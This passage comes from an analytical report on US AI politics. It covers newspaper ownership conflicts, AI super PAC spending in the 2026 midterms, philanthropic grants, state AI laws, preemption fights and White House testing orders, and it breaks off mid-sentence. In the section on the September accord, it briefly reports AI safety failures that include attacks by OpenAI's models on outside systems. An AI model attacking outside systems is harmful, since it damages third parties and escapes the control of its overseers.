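| 18 October 2025 | Editorial urging Washington to approve self-driving cars | Amazon's car company, Zoox, planned to launch there | None |
| 25 October 2025 | Editorial defending Trump's White House ballroom | Amazon helped to pay for it | Added the next day, without telling readers |
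| 28 May 2026 | Guest column calling data centres essential to military power | Amazon's data centres | None |
| 8 June 2026 | Editorial criticising politicians who oppose data centres | Amazon's data centres | None |

OpenAI also pays the *Post* to show its articles in ChatGPT, and Farhi found that opinion pieces about ChatGPT itself left this out.

In a brief response, *Post* spokesperson Olivia Petersen told Washingtonian that editorials which mention Amazon or Bezos "in a meaningful way" aim to make his ownership clear, and that the paper's website states who owns it. She declined to discuss particular articles. The practice she described would not cover an editorial that promotes data centres without naming Amazon. The opinion editor, Adam O'Neal, did not reply to either outlet. In October 2024, before the new policy, Bezos defended his record by challenging readers to find one case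 since 2013 in which he had pressed anyone at the *Post* to favour his interests.

*Post* news reporters, by contrast, have covered the noise, water use and electricity demands of data centres. A front-page story on 7 June 2026 about opposition to an Amazon site in Ohio mentioned Bezos. Regular readers of the whole paper would therefore also have seen the arguments against data centres.

This evidence shows that Bezos had a conflict of interest and gave an instruction consistent with it. It is weaker evidence that he caused the *Post*'s support for data centres. He chose an opinion editor to promote free markets, and such an editor might support data centres even if Bezos had no stake in Amazon. Martin and Yurukoglu cited earlier research which found that owners' politics were not an important influence on the slant of American newspapers. The *Post* may be an exception, since few owners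 publish their instructions.

No one has measured whether the editorials changed any reader's opinion of AI. Research on voting suggests that Bezos was too sure when he argued that endorsements of presidential candidates "do nothing to tip the scales of an election". Martin and Yurukoglu cite one study in which newspaper endorsements won votes when they were unexpected, and another in which reading a newspaper raised the Democratic vote for governor of Virginia in 2005, whatever the paper's slant. Praise for data centres is unlikely to surprise readers who know that Amazon's founder owns the paper, but readers who don't know may find it more convincing, so the missing disclosures could matter.

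Comparing *Post* readers' opinions before and after February 2025 wouldn't show whether the paper's editorials had persuaded them. More than 300,000 digital subscribers cancelled after Bezos blocked the paper's endorsement of Harris, and another 75,000 after the changes to the opinion section, according to Folkenflik. Those who left were probably more critical of Bezos than those who stayed, so the remaining readers could agree with him more on average even if no editorial had changed anyone's mind. A better test would be to show randomly chosen readers one of the data-centre editorials, some with a sentence about who owns the paper and some without, and ask them some weeks later what they think of data centres.

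## Campaign spending and grants by technology billionaires and AI companies

The midterms of November 2026 were the first congressional elections with large super PACs focused on AI. These groups spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Some of the donors want light regulation of AI, while others want strict rules.

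### What super PACs and non-profits must disclose

Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates or plan advertisements with them. They must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports.

A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may campaign on issues without naming its donors. It may also take part in elections, as long as this isn't its main activity. NOTUS, a political news site, explains that such a group can run "issue ads" that praise or attack a candidate's record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", it generally has to report only its total income, once a year, to the tax authorities. It must report more if it runs broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election.

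When a 501(c)(4) non-profit gives money to a super PAC, the FEC report lists the non-profit as the donor, so voters can't tell who gave the non-profit the money. Both AI camps have a non-profit as well as super PACs.

### Who paid for each side

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is the largest AI super PAC network. It supports light regulation and preemption of state AI laws. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC on 30 January, lists $50.1 million in contributions up to the end of 2025. Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave the other $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker.

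Most of the network's spending on candidates goes through affiliates. Think Big, which works in Democratic races, spent $18.7 million, and American Mission, which backs Republicans, spent $16.3 million. A third affiliate, Building the Future, began advertising only in mid-October. It spent $2.51 million, all on one Senate candidate, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PACs' filings account for only $80.8 million over the whole election cycle. The rest may be in the network's linked non-profit, Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors, or it may include pledges that donors have not yet paid. Some spending is also hard to trace. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed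 more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, and the network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), leads the other side. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run it. It wants states to keep their power to regulate AI, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and developers of advanced AI to be required to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Of its three super PACs, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports both.

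Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to opponents of regulation, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Critics suggest that Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its own business, as Citation Needed's *Public First* notes. At the end of June, a person familiar with the matter said the company had given nothing more, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

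Anthropic seems to have made a second gift in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, links to a Reuters report of 22 July about a $20 million donation, but Citation Needed's tracker still lists a total of $20 million. According to Sledge, Anthropic gave money on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition may have had little effect, because a non-profit that receives money for other purposes can spend more of its unrestricted money on elections. Between April and June, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

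Dario Amodei personally contributed $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and several Anthropic researchers gave six-figure sums. Employees of Google and OpenAI also contributed, although OpenAI's president funds an opposing network.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, with states free to make their own laws |
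| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans, $25 million together | Anthropic, at least $20 million |
| Spent on races for Congress | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races (to 22 October) |
| Largest single campaign | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Linked non-profit | Build American AI, donors undisclosed | Public First Action, most donors undisclosed |

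Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency, says it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. If so, most of that money came from people or companies it has not named.

By late June, safety groups had spent more on elections than groups that want lighter rules, even though Axios described the safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports totals of nearly $28 million for the safety groups and $22 million for the others. Over the whole campaign, however, Leading the Future spent more than Public First and still had just over $20 million left at the end.

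The Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC, is much smaller, with nearly $400,000 at the end of June. Democratic organisers founded it with support from technology workers. It supports strict safety rules and stronger workers' rights, and says it is fighting attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections.

Meta has concentrated on state elections. Its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on candidates who favour AI, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), which credits the figure to the *New York Times*. This planned amount is far more than Leading the Future spent on Congress. Meta and Google also created a $10 million super PAC for candidates for California's legislature.

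### What the advertisements were about

Most advertisements from AI super PACs in the Texas congressional primaries never mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and came closest to mentioning AI when it praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Its advertisement for Jessica Steinmann promised American innovation alongside support for the police and a lower cost of living. The groups' names do not make the connection to AI clear either, and a viewer could easily mistake Jobs and Democracy PAC for a trade union campaign.

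The groups had good reason to avoid the subject. In polls, most voters are sceptical of AI and don't want data centres near their homes, so a candidate praised for supporting the industry could lose votes. Groups that want regulation run less risk of putting voters off by mentioning AI, but voters who care mainly about prices or immigration may still respond better to advertisements about those issues.

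An advertisement that doesn't mention AI can't do much to change what viewers think of AI. It can still affect who makes AI policy, even if opinion on AI doesn't change at all. For example, a voter could help elect an opponent of AI regulation because an advertisement described the candidate as loyal to Trump. The message experiments are therefore a poor guide to the effects of this kind of spending.

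Some groups did campaign on AI itself. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future openly promoted AI in Kansas and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". Non-profits such as Build American AI also run campaigns about AI. They might influence opinion more directly than the super PACs do, but much less of their spending appears in public records.

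### The fight over Alex Bores

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First and other groups that favour regulation spent about $19 million supporting him, according to Rogelberg.

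Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The attack may have lost Bores votes, but the result is weak evidence that it decided the race, because Lasher was already the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into supporting him. With Bloomberg's money included, spending for and against Bores was roughly level, so the totals do little to explain his defeat.

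The industry also gained little on policy from Lasher's victory. He had co-sponsored Bores's AI law, campaigned on AI safety, and promised on election night not to take direction from either company. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a supporter of regulation who noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate. Public First had spent money supporting Bores, a well-known advocate of regulation, but he lost.

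The contest did attract attention to AI. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. As the losing candidate, he has a reason to say so, but a $27 million fight between AI companies plausibly got more people talking about AI policy than the same amount spent on advertisements about the cost of living would have. This would be an example of agenda-setting, whether or not either side intended it.

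### Why win rates mislead

By July 2026, 26 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had faced primary voters, and 25 had won, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The exception was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. This 96% success rate is evidence of great influence only if few of these candidates would have won anyway.

If each of the 26 candidates had a 90% chance of winning without any help, an average of 23.4 would have won (26 × 0.9), only 1.6 fewer than the actual total of 25. If the races were also independent, 25 or more candidates would win about a quarter of the time by luck.

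A real effect would be hard to detect in such a record. If the money had raised every candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 95%, the expected number of wins would have risen only from 23.4 to 24.7. Public First's record has the same weakness. It had backed candidates in 11 races by then, and all of them won except Bores. Candidates with a 90% chance each would be expected to win 9.9 of the 11.

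The 90% figure is an assumption, and the candidates' true chances varied a lot. In west Texas, Tom Sell won 40% of the first-round vote, more than twice the share of any rival, before American Mission spent anything. It then spent about $579,000 on his runoff. American Mission's spending is more likely to have made a difference for Gober, because it paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf in a crowded primary for an open seat. Voters in such a race can't choose by party and may know little about the candidates, so advertising can influence them more.

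The win rate of Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, depended heavily on which races it chose. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated those races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

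Competitive races are a fairer test of campaign spending, but they can understate its effect. A super PAC may spend money to help a struggling candidate who still loses, but by less than she would have without it. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need many similar races in which super PACs supported some candidates and not others for reasons unrelated to their chances of winning.

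### The results in November

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring fast AI development struggled to turn their money into victories in the elections of 3 November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress. By the next morning, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money, and the side the groups backed had lost nine of them. Most of the money in those races came from crypto groups, including $64 million spent in Ohio in a failed attempt to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

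The table gives the main competitive races with AI money, mostly from White's results. The South Carolina total comes from Citation Needed.

| Race | AI group and its spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
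| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
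| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The simplest explanation for these results is that Republicans did badly that night and the AI money made little visible difference. In this table, the safety groups did well when they opposed Republicans and badly when they supported one in Alabama. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans with money from either AI camp also lost. Public First, however, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, as Stan reported.

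South Carolina is the best evidence that AI money can hurt the candidate it supports. The state normally votes Republican by a wide margin. Graham took over her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in July, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes a television advertisement that said data centres were bankrolling Graham's campaign to avoid regulation. Critics used the donation against her, which fits the Politico poll in which backing from opponents of AI regulation hurt candidates on balance.

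Graham would have been open to the attack even without the money, though, because she had said in an August debate that the country needed to build data centres. The industry may also have spent so much on her because she was already at risk of losing. Late October polls showed the race tied at 48% each.

Leading the Future mostly avoided such contests. Sledge calculated in late October that AI super PACs had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Those votes are much better evidence of opinion on data centres than any candidate's defeat, but they are weak evidence of whether people want Congress to regulate AI models.

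### Fairshake and the fear of becoming a target

A super PAC can influence Congress without persuading many voters. It can support likely winners, who may then take its calls. It can also attack one or two opponents so heavily that other legislators decide not to risk the same treatment. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

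Fairshake's reputation comes from the 2024 elections. It spent heavily against Brown, who lost his Ohio seat, and claimed credit for his defeat. Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto company Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on digital currencies that the crypto industry wanted. Fear of Fairshake may have helped it pass, but Trump had promised to support crypto and his party controlled both houses, so the law might well have passed anyway.

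Leading the Future copied this approach and hired some of the same people. Josh Vlasto, who advised Fairshake, now heads Leading the Future, and OpenAI executive Chris Lehane helped set up both, according to White. Andreessen's firm has funded both networks.

The approach seems to have worked less well for AI than it did for crypto in 2024. Lasher beat Bores but promised to pursue much the same agenda. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state Senate and won, according to Axios. An article republished by Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, cited a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who said it was unlikely to repeat its attack on Bores against anyone else. If legislators believe that, they have much less reason to fear being attacked in the same way.

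Legislators also had less reason to fear a public reaction when they gave the crypto industry what it wanted, because few voters cared about crypto. AI is more visible, and Public First has promised money to legislators who are attacked for supporting safeguards. But AI still ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites, even though it had risen more than any other issue.

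Successful deterrence is hard to observe because it might mean that nobody introduces a bill. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that legislators will probably listen to an industry that can spend so much, and may be afraid to anger it. On that view, the $20 million Leading the Future has left is still useful because the group can threaten to spend it in the next election. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, instead thinks the groups are electing people who already agree with them, not trying to change the minds of those who don't.

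### Grants for research, fellowships and journalism

Charitable grants can affect policy earlier than campaign money, because they help pay for the researchers, advisers and reporters politicians rely on. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are among the largest funders of AI safety work. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

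Both men were early investors in Anthropic, which gives them a financial as well as a charitable interest in AI policy. But both were funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so the investment was probably not their original motive.

The best-known complaint is about congressional staff. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative catastrophes instead of present harms, and towards licensing rules that would benefit the largest AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied directing the fellows' work.

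A funder can have influence without giving instructions by choosing fellows who already worry about catastrophic AI risk and may raise it in meetings unprompted. However, an office that asks for an AI fellow is probably already interested in regulating AI, so its later bills aren't evidence that the fellow made a difference. Comparing offices that received a fellow with offices that applied but didn't get one would be more informative, particularly if the matching was partly random. Politico reported two months later that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association.

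Journalism grants raise a similar problem. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds fellowships for reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms, and its funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. It also publishes Transformer, whose campaign finance tracker supplied one of the spending figures above. Anyone can check that figure against FEC filings, but a funder's influence over which stories reporters pursue would be harder to detect. Tarbell says that its funders have no control over coverage, although a reporter who hopes for another grant might avoid offending them without being asked. A content analysis could compare Tarbell fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same desk, but a difference might not be due to the funding, because reporters who apply for an AI fellowship may already be more worried about AI.

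## How politicians' positions on AI regulation have formed and shifted

State legislators began writing AI laws years before the industry had super PACs. The political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff studied that period in *How new issues become polarized*. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey, and 129 (about 2%) answered. They also traced how AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

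In the survey, 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The parties also disagreed about particular uses such as policing, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

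Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took the survey. Samples that small could easily miss a real gap of 15 points, so the survey is weak evidence that the parties agreed on anything. The 33-point gap on policing, however, is too large to be due to chance.

### Four triggers of partisanship

Jacobson and colleagues argue that a new issue can stay bipartisan until something connects it to an older quarrel. They identify four possible triggers:

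- **The problem definition**, meaning what legislators say is wrong. Secrecy and loss of privacy worried both parties, while talk of racial bias tended to divide them.
- **The policy tool.** Republicans accepted rules that made companies inform people about AI more readily than rules that made companies report data to the state.
- **The stakeholders**, meaning who testifies and lobbies. A contest between business groups and civil rights groups looks familiar to legislators, and they take their usual sides.
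- **The policy area**, such as criminal justice or insurance. Each area has its own lobbyists, experts and long-running arguments.

AI doesn't clearly belong to any one policy area, so a bill's sponsor has some freedom to choose an area where the parties are less hostile. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

The clearest example is Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessments, programs that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill that required proof that such tools were free of bias. His supporters said the tools could discriminate by race. Another legislator denied this, and a lawyer representing Idaho's defence lawyers called the bill "a solution in search of a problem", arguing that the existing bail system was already unfair.

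Chaney then changed the problem definition, arguing that even an unbiased program was objectionable because nobody could see how much weight it gave to each fact about a defendant. After the bill narrowly passed its committee, he also changed the policy tool. The new version no longer required proof of fairness and gave the public access to the documents behind the programs, with no exception for trade secrets. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union helped change the policy area by describing a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used in health care decisions. Legislators could now see the bill as being more about government computers than crime, and it passed unanimously.

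The bill was also unusual in that a trade group for companies that insure bail helped draft it. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to make risk assessments harder to use. In this case, industry influence led to more regulation of AI.

The table compares the five laws in the study.

| Law | Main requirement | Main problem discussed | Support |
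|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents on pretrial tools | Secrecy | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must get consent before AI reviews a video interview | Secrecy and privacy | Both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that let AI alone choose whom to interview must report applicants' race | Racial bias | Some Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their pricing systems and report the results | Discrimination | Party-line vote |
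| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on buying facial recognition for police and schools | Several, including discrimination | Some Republicans supported it |

The first four laws fit the idea that racial bias was the trigger. The fifth fits less well. Discrimination came up and the rule was strict, yet some Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for it. Six academics had testified in favour, and police witnesses disagreed among themselves. The laws differed in too many ways to tell which trigger mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they can't show whether the same triggers caused other bills to fail.

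AI developers were poorly organised in these debates. Only two witnesses spoke against Colorado's facial recognition bill, one of them from the developer Clearview AI. Developers now have lobbyists in many states and the backing of super PACs, so a sponsor would probably find it harder to repeat what Chaney did.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local Republican officials became much more favourable to AI regulation in the months after ChatGPT's release. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed random samples of elected officials in counties, towns and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

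The position gap halved, from 32 points to 16. Given the sample sizes, the narrowing is probably real, although the margin of error on the 16-point change is about 11 points. Different officials answered each time, so some of the change could reflect who chose to reply.

This is the opposite of polarisation, and it happened before Trump or other national leaders had made AI a partisan issue. The second survey ran around the time of the two open letters of 2023, which may have influenced officials, but they had also had six months to try ChatGPT and read about it. The survey can't separate these causes. In both years many officials said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, so they were probably open to persuasion from any side.

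### The fight over preemption

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's tax bill. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, supported the ban, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

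Opposition to the ban was less complete than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, collapsed. They had agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws. She withdrew less than 24 hours later, arguing that states had passed privacy and AI laws while Congress had failed to, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Other Republicans wanted to keep their own states' laws, or objected that the ban put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also opposed the ban, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

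The technology companies failed to save the ban, even though they had allies in the White House and Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". The argument about China didn't save it either. Pressure from ordinary voters is an unlikely explanation for the defeat, since Americans rarely searched the internet for "AI regulation" until the following month. Opposition from state officials defending their own powers is a better explanation. These officials could contact their states' senators directly, and many belonged to the same party as the ban's supporters.

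By November, Republicans in Congress were trying again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order. An executive order can't cancel state laws, so this one relied on indirect pressure. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money, including broadband grants (AGORA, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). It also called for a proposal to Congress for a national standard that would override state laws.

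According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, that proposal would leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety. Blackburn had objected to the earlier ban partly because it threatened such laws, so her side influenced the new plan even though it couldn't stop the order. On preemption itself, Trump gave Sacks and Andreessen much of what the Senate had refused them in July. He already agreed with them, and his December order didn't need senators' votes.

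The order divided Republicans. In interviews with NOTUS the following week, Representative Byron Donalds of Florida opposed a blanket ban on state laws, Clay Higgins of Louisiana wanted states to experiment, and Mike Lawler of New York wanted a federal framework but did not strongly oppose a role for states. A Republican strategist had warned the party's leaders in a memo not to tie themselves to "a historically unpopular tech industry".

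Ron DeSantis and Josh Hawley both oppose the position of Sacks and Andreessen, but they could disagree about a strict national law. DeSantis defends Florida's right to write its own rules, and the state's legislature was considering an AI "bill of rights". Hawley is more willing to use federal power. In 2025 he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a law requiring developers to submit advanced AI systems for government testing.

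It is hard to tell how far public opinion drove this revolt. In a poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, more than 40% of Trump voters opposed blocking state AI laws. That is a lot of dissent, but it amounts to the opposition "by a wide margin" that the institute's Michael Toscano described to NOTUS only if very few supported the idea. Donalds doubted that anyone would vote against Republicans over it, and Higgins said he didn't care about the politics. Politicians benefit from claiming to act on principle, but the number of governors who objected in mid-2025, before AI was a big campaign issue, makes the claim more believable.

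Preemption has also made cooperation between the parties harder. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required audits of the leading AI developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In July a bipartisan group introduced a separate bill that took audits and transparency reports from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Chaney had saved his Idaho bill in a similar way, by keeping the provisions on openness and dropping the divisive ones.

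Democrats will control Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### Anthropic and the testing of new models

A security problem prompted the strongest push for federal oversight in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with Wall Street executives to warn them, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*.

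Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Trump administration over a Pentagon contract, part of a dispute about military and surveillance uses of its models. The White House then stopped the company from offering its Mythos model to more businesses, citing national security. According to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), the White House did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government.

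The unequal treatment could have been retaliation. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials with wide discretion over testing could "weaponize" it against companies like Anthropic. But Mythos came first and alarmed officials more, so they may have reacted to it more strongly for that reason. By 2 June Anthropic had given access to another 150 organisations, which suggests the restriction had ended or eased. If retaliation played a part, Amodei's prominence had reduced his company's influence with the government.

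The administration spent weeks negotiating an order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies up to 90 days to test advanced models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, all spoke with him between the previous evening and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off the ceremony while some invited executives were travelling to it. He told reporters the order could get in the way of America's lead over China.

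One of Axios's sources gave a different main reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". That may explain why he was easy to persuade, but it doesn't explain the timing, because he presumably disliked regulation just as much when the White House sent out the invitations. Rivalry with China doesn't explain the timing either, because it wasn't new. The phone calls were new, so they are the best explanation, though Trump may also have looked closely at the text only at the last moment. The accounts rely on anonymous sources, some of whom would benefit from making Sacks and his friends look powerful.

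Semafor reported that the campaign, which also relied on calls, succeeded because Musk and others had sympathisers at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. But opinion in those offices was divided. The week before, the council's director, Kevin Hassett, had suggested that the government might license AI models much as it approves drugs.

A Future of Life Institute poll, however, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory testing in an open letter that week. The technology industry was divided over the order, which Anthropic and OpenAI both supported. Those who argued against regulation persuaded a president who already leaned towards their view, so the billionaires' influence does not fully explain the outcome.

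Their victory lasted 12 days, until Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and the commerce secretary gained a role in consultations. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, so they got about four-fifths of the reduction they sought.

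According to Politico, Sacks had told Trump that voluntary testing could turn into licensing. The signed order has a clause stating that it does not authorize compulsory licensing, as the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out. BGR doesn't list that clause among the notable changes from the May draft, so it was probably already there. Sacks's calls may therefore have changed the order less than his objections suggest.

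The security problem best explains why an order survived at all. Mythos still existed after the phone calls, and OpenAI had nearly caught up with it. Public opinion is a weaker explanation, because voters had wanted testing all along and Trump still postponed the order. The technology figures seem to have been able to delay the policy and shorten the testing period, but not to stop it.

### The September accord

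On 29 September, two weeks after calling AI's dangers a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

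TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that the executives who met Trump included Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But access alone can't explain the result, because some of these executives had asked for federal oversight, and Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks was more positive, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance also praised working with companies instead of regulating them. As in May, the technology figures who did best were those whose views were closest to the president's, so it is difficult to tell whether they influenced him or simply agreed with him.

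Security incidents probably forced Trump to act. The accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, including attacks by OpenAI's models on outside systems. An election five weeks away gave him another reason to be seen acting, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) noted growing calls for tighter rules. Incidents and public worry rose together, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

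Rivalry with China helps explain why the accord was so light. Trump still presented AI as a race and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with its leader, Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But the rivalry doesn't explain the timing well, because it was just as strong when Trump refused to sign in May.

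### Why leaders might want a divided public

Trump made these decisions without first winning over the many voters who wanted stricter rules. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, considers mathematically when leaders would pay to change public opinion instead. In the model, an "elite" governs but can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The model has these variables:

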